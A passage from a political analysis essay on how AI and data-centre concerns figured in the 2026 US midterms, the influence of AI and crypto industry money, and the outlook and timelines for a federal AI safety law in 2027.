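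If data centres made people angrier about prices, and that anger led them to vote Democratic, both camps are partly right. They would still disagree about how many Democrats would have lost without the issue, which none of the evidence shows. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but so did most people who disliked the president, and they were often the same people.

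Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records that favoured the AI industry. This would be evidence that those records hurt them only if Republicans who kept their seats were less friendly to the industry, and the article doesn't give a figure for that group. Republicans in Congress tend to support data centres, so a random group of them would include many supporters.

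The evidence from campaign advertising is mixed. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with adverts about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. Between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies had run two adverts that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies, but it rightly notes that election campaigns test a message before paying to broadcast it. However, Reason mentions an analysis in which Democrats who led with data centres did worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so voters had no choice between the parties on the issue. Another explanation may be that Democrats in difficult races were more willing to try a new message.

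AI probably changed few votes for Congress, but it may have influenced politicians a good deal more. Much of the industry's influence came from politicians' fear that its money would end their careers. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how the cryptocurrency industry built similar fear by giving to candidates who were going to win anyway. In competitive races, most of both industries' money went to candidates who lost. Members of Congress can see those results, which may make them less afraid of the money, whatever caused the losses.

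### From bills to binding rules

New committee chairs can put pressure on AI companies in January without passing a bill or needing the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and predicts hearings, document requests and subpoenas about how companies test models before release and monitor them afterwards. It advises clients to be careful about voluntary promises and to check that those promises match what the company tells Congress. Subpoenas could bring out the evidence about AI-driven research that companies now keep to themselves, though they can't stop anyone from training a model.

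Democrats plan a "flood" of bills on AI systems and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver. Transformer published her essay in a series that included a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

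The Democrats are close enough to the votes they need that a law is possible. Opponents can block most bills in the Senate unless 60 senators vote to proceed, so with 55 seats the Democrats need five Republicans, which looks achievable. To override a veto they would need two thirds of each chamber, which means 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives if every Democrat votes yes. Those Republicans would have to defy their own president on an issue that 1% of voters put first in Buchanan's poll.

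Hashim is optimistic and suspects that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He thinks the defeat could lead Trump to sign something that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) worries more about the Democrats, warning that both parties have a history of giving in to the industry's money and its threats about the economy and national security, and that companies are already courting the winners.

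Haven's worry is the more serious one for people who care about frontier AI. Voters would notice if Congress did nothing about electricity prices, children's chatbots or jobs, but very few would notice if it dropped the requirement for government approval from a bill with "AI safety" in its title. In New York and California, the ban on releasing dangerous models was the part of the legislation that didn't survive. Three years of public concern have made a federal AI law much more likely, but there are still few organised voters who would punish Congress for a weak one.

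Even a strong law would not bind developers immediately. If Trump signed one in April 2027 and it took effect as quickly as California's SB 53, developers would have to comply by about July. If it followed the timetable of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, developers' duties would begin in July 2028 and regulators could first fine them in July 2029. By then, on the earlier forecasts, AI could already be doing most of the research needed to build its successors.
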